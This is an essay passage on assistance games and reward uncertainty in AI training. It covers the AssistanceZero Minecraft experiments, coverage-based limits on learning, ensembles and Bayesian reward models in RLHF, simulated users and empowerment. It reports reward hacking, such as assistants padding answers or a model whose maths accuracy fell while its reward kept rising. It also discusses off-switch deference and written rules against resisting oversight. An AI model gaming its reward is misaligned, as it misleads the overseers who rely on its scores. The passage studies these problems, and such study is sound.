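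The search simulates what might happen next. At each step, it picks an action for the assistant that looks promising or that it has rarely tried, samples the person's response from the fourth prediction, and averages the score over the possible houses in the third. When it reaches a situation it has not simulated before, it uses the second prediction to estimate the reward still to come. After many such runs, the assistant favours the action that the search tried most often. In training, the network learns to predict the search's choices, the reward that followed, what the simulated person did, and the actual house, which is available to the training program.

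With a simulated person who imitated real players, the average results were:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| PPO, first version | 72% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best version | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

The assistant did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned the search off after training, so its advantage did not come from extra computation during the test. But a version without memory of earlier steps did not help, as one would expect if the assistant has to infer which house the person wants from what they have done.

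#### Simulating a person

The assistant needed far more practice than real people could provide, so the researchers had to simulate them. They recorded 18 building sessions with five people, half of them with an experienced player helping who could not see the plan. They then compared several models of a builder working alone:

| Builder | House completed after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
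| Real people | 25% | 95% |
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 79% | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 9% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with search | 26% | 91% |

The imitator predicted people's next actions well, but its small errors added up over a session. The combined model, which searches for actions that earn reward while favouring those to which the imitator assigns high probability, produced the best assistants. Models that simply maximised reward, including the Boltzmann-style one, produced the worst. This is a reason for caution, because most of the theory assumes that people act roughly to maximise reward.

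Learning how people behave was unusually easy in this setting because the researchers had given each person a plan, so they knew θ for every recording. Nobody can record people pursuing everything they want in life and label each recording with the right reward.

#### Tests with real people

Sixteen people each built the same house five times, once for practice and then, in random order, alone and with each of three assistants. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several liked how it learned from corrections. After they broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break the others.

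Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but they did not compare the two. Their imitation-trained assistant corresponds only to the stage before RLHF, when developers train a model to copy good examples. They explain that a full comparison would have required people to judge single actions. More than half are movements, and it is hard to say whether stepping left is more helpful than stepping up.

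The imitator also had much less to learn from, because its examples of good assistance came from the nine recorded sessions with a helper, while AssistanceZero practised at length with a simulated person and received the true reward. So the experiment is good evidence that a machine can plan with an enormous number of possible goals, and weaker evidence that assistance games are the best way to train an assistant. The experiment did not test the safety argument, because no one tried to switch the assistant off and the true reward was always one that the assistant could represent.

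### How much can efficient learning guarantee?

AssistanceZero has no guarantee like the one Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved for repeated rounds of one action and one reply. In that setting, their algorithms approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best fixed pair's reward.

A small example shows where this number comes from. Suppose a woman can press one of two buttons, and her assistant then brings her a dish. She has one of six possible tastes, all equally likely. Dish A satisfies tastes 1 to 4, dish B satisfies 1, 2 and 5, and dish C satisfies 3, 4 and 6. Two buttons can call for only two dishes, so the problem is to pick the two that satisfy the most tastes. An obvious method is to take the best dish first and then the one that satisfies the most remaining tastes. This method picks A and then either B or C, which satisfies five tastes, while B and C together satisfy all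 six.

Trying every menu is easy with two buttons but impractical with fifty buttons and thousands of dishes. The step-by-step method always does fairly well because a dish adds less to a menu that already covers more tastes, a property called *submodularity*. With k buttons, each choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best menu's score, so the final gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of that score. This is 25% for two buttons and approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as k grows. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues need a more elaborate algorithm because the players learn as they go, but it relies on the same property and reaches the same fraction.

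To prove that no efficient algorithm can do better in every game, they show how to turn any *maximum coverage* problem, in which you pick k sets from a list to cover as many items as possible, into an assistance game. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that beating 1 − 1/e (about 63%) on maximum coverage is NP-hard, which means that a fast way to do it would give a fast way to solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. An efficient learner that beat 63% in every assistance game would therefore make it possible to solve all of these problems quickly with the help of random choices. Few computer scientists expect this possibility, written RP = NP, to be true. The limit applies to the hardest games, and many real ones may be easier.

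The guarantee also requires that the person's preferences do not depend on how the game is going. In a game with three preferences and only two signals, an opponent who could choose the person's preference each round would keep the person and machine at least a sixth of a point per round below the best fixed pair of strategies, however long they played. So the theorem does not cover someone like Bob, whose wants changed in response to what the machine showed him. It also does not cover long conversations about one fixed preference, which is what most people have with an assistant.

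### What language models keep of the reward

Developers who use RLHF show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then train a *reward model*, a neural network that scores answers, to predict these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. Finally, they train the assistant to produce answers that score highly without straying too far from how it wrote before.

The reward model's weights correspond to θ. Training produces one setting of the weights that makes people's choices likely, though many other settings would fit about as well. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, notes that most approaches to reward modeling still rely on a single reward estimate for each answer.

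The score used to train an assistant isn't a true average over every reward that fits the evidence. If it were, a machine that can't learn any more would lose nothing by acting on it. The score may be badly wrong for answers unlike those that people compared, and training favors answers that score highly, including those whose scores are too high, which is called *reward hacking*. For example, if people often preferred longer answers because they contained more information, an assistant may learn to pad its answers.

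#### Measuring the uncertainty

The commonest remedy is an *ensemble*, a group of reward models with different random starting points. Where their scores disagree, the developers treat the reward as uncertain. A cheaper one keeps most of the network fixed and treats only its last layer as unknown. The reward is then θ · z, where z lists the features that the network has found in the answer, and the uncertainty is

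u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

H is a table that grows as people compare answers that differ in those features, so u is small for features that the comparisons have covered well and large for unfamiliar ones.

*RewardUQ* tested four methods, including these two, on networks with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. No method was best in every case. The network's size and starting point mattered more than the choice of method, and the methods that kept the network fixed did much better if it had already been trained to judge answers. The study checked the accuracy of the uncertainty estimates but did not use them to train an assistant.

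Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, built a reward model from hidden factors, each with a probability distribution instead of a single value. Their prior pushes most factors towards zero, so a feature that helps explain only some of the comparisons tends to drop out. After training on 40,000 comparisons, a small model chose people's preferred answer 74.2% of the time, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary reward model and 69.9% for an ensemble. On a test in which the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 to 0.123.

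Duan and colleagues also trained an assistant with their method. Two experts compared 50 of its answers with the original model's, preferring the new assistant's 51% of the time and the original's 31%. This suggests that the training helped, but the experts did not compare the assistant with one trained the same way using an ordinary reward model. The gains may also come more from the prior, which discourages reliance on things like answer length, than from tracking uncertainty.

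#### Using it

Once developers have measured the uncertainty, they have to decide what to do about it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several popular rules are versions of one formula:

cautious score = −λ log E[exp(−r/λ)]

Here r is the uncertain reward, E averages over its possible values, and λ sets how cautious the score is. When λ is very large, the cautious score is the plain average. As λ shrinks to zero, the cautious score becomes the lowest score in the ensemble. In between, it is roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2λ, and this is exact if the possible rewards follow a bell curve.

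Suppose eight reward models give an answer 2 points and the other two give it −3. The average is 1 and the variance is 4:

| λ | Cautious score | Average minus variance/2λ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −2.60 | −7 |

If all ten models give a second answer 0.5, an assistant that maximises the average will choose the first answer, as will one with λ = 10, but one with λ = 1 will choose the second. The last row shows that the common shortcut can be far too pessimistic, since it scores the first answer below −3, the lowest score any model gave it.

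Hahami and colleagues also found that a natural Bayesian version of the calculation gives uncertain answers a bonus rather than a penalty, because they might turn out to be very good. So here, as in Lavaland, designers have to add the caution themselves. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test which rule trains the best assistant.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a penalty of this kind when an assistant writes several answers and a reward model picks one. The more answers there are, the more likely the reward model is to overrate one of them, so the method lowers the scores of unusual answers before choosing. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) instead reduces the reward during training wherever the machine's own estimates disagree or the people judging it do. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in grid worlds and simulated robots,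 with three simulated judges, but the paper does not show that the method works for language models.

Singha states the assumption behind it openly: large errors in the reward occur only where there is a lot of uncertainty.

#### When every model makes the same mistake

That assumption fails if all the reward models are wrong in the same way. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the models' errors cancel out on average, an assistant trained on n of them approaches the best possible reward as n grows. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many models would roughly halve it. But if the models share a bias, adding more only brings the assistant closer to behaviour that scores highly under the biased reward.

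*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found several kinds of reward hacking that ensembles of reward models did not prevent. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model was trained on maths problems, with rewards based on the judgements of several other models. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.

As with the woman who regretted her crisps, more data reduces the machine's uncertainty without correcting its error. If people consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, ten reward models trained on their choices will agree with one another, so the measured uncertainty will be low where the reward is wrong.

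### Asking the user

All these methods use uncertainty during the assistant's training. In an assistance game, the assistant would also account for its uncertainty about the person it is talking to.

Suppose a user asks for code that sorts a list of people by name, and half of all users mean first names while the other half mean surnames. If the right version scores 1 point, the wrong version scores 0, and asking a question first subtracts 0.1, then guessing scores 0.5 on average and asking scores 0.9. But a rater comparing the two replies sees finished code next to a question, and may well prefer the code. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF discourages clarifying questions for this reason.

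They sketch how an assistance game could train a language model instead. For coding, θ would be a set of tests the finished program must pass. The assistant would not see these tests, so it would do better by asking what the user wanted. If some tests were hidden from the user too, it would also do better by fixing bugs she would never have noticed. For general conversation, θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had done the task. A judge that knows the task should be harder to deceive than the user, though it could still mistake bad work for good.

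*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trains assistants in much this way. A language model summarises users' goals from real conversations, and a simulated user then pursues one of these goals. The assistant sees only the messages, while the judge also sees the goal. This setup has the main parts of an assistance game, and it also needs a good model of people. The paper warns that an assistant may learn to suit its simulated user and do badly with real users.

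*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that language models make poor stand-ins for users because developers have trained them to be perfect assistants. They are too cooperative and too well organised, and they rarely end a conversation. An assistant would learn little about when to ask questions from a user who always explains herself clearly. The paper also trained models specifically to play users, and these gave a more realistic picture of how well an assistant handled coding and maths.

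*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) also uses simulated users to train an assistant to ask about vague requests, but focuses more on how it affects real users. It notes that a similar earlier project tested its assistant with only five people. Researchers are actively developing the idea for language models, but nobody has yet shown for chat what Laidlaw and colleagues showed for Minecraft.

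### Helping without inferring a reward

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed instead that an assistant should increase a person's ability to control what happens, without inferring her goal. Researchers call this ability *empowerment* and measure it by how much knowing her actions helps predict the future state of the world.

A woman in a wheelchair is in a hallway with four closed doors that she can't open. Whatever she does, she stays in the hallway, so her empowerment is zero. If an assistant opens one door, she can reach two places, the hallway and the room, and her empowerment rises to 1 bit. If it opens all four, she can reach five places, and her empowerment is about 2.3 bits. The assistant has helped her without knowing which room she wants.

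This avoids some of the harm a wrong guess can do, and it needs no list of possible goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that, over a long enough horizon, empowerment sets a lower limit on how well the person can do by her own reward. But the proof still depends on a prior, in which all reward functions in a broad family are equally likely. Real people's wants are much less evenly spread. If she nearly always goes to the kitchen, three of the four doors are a waste of time. Many useful jobs also close off options. Baking a cake uses up eggs that could have become an omelette, so an assistant that optimized only for her control might not bake it.

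### Deference as a written rule

In the off-switch game, a machine lets people stop it because it is unsure what they want. The companies that build today's assistants write deference into the documents that describe how their models should behave, rather than relying on that uncertainty.

Anthropic asks its Claude models, in the constitution it published for them in January 2026, not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Claude may disagree openly but should not resist by lying or sabotage. The constitution gives this very high priority, and Anthropic does not want it to depend on Claude's uncertainty about its own judgement. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it.

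The uncertainty in this argument is the developers' uncertainty about the machine. A model that follows the rule should keep deferring even when it is sure, rightly or wrongly, of what people want, so the problem of fully updated deference does not arise in the same form.

Microsoft takes a similar approach in its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct of September 2026. As the magazine THE Journal reported that month, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Writing such rules is easier than training a model to follow them, and Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training.
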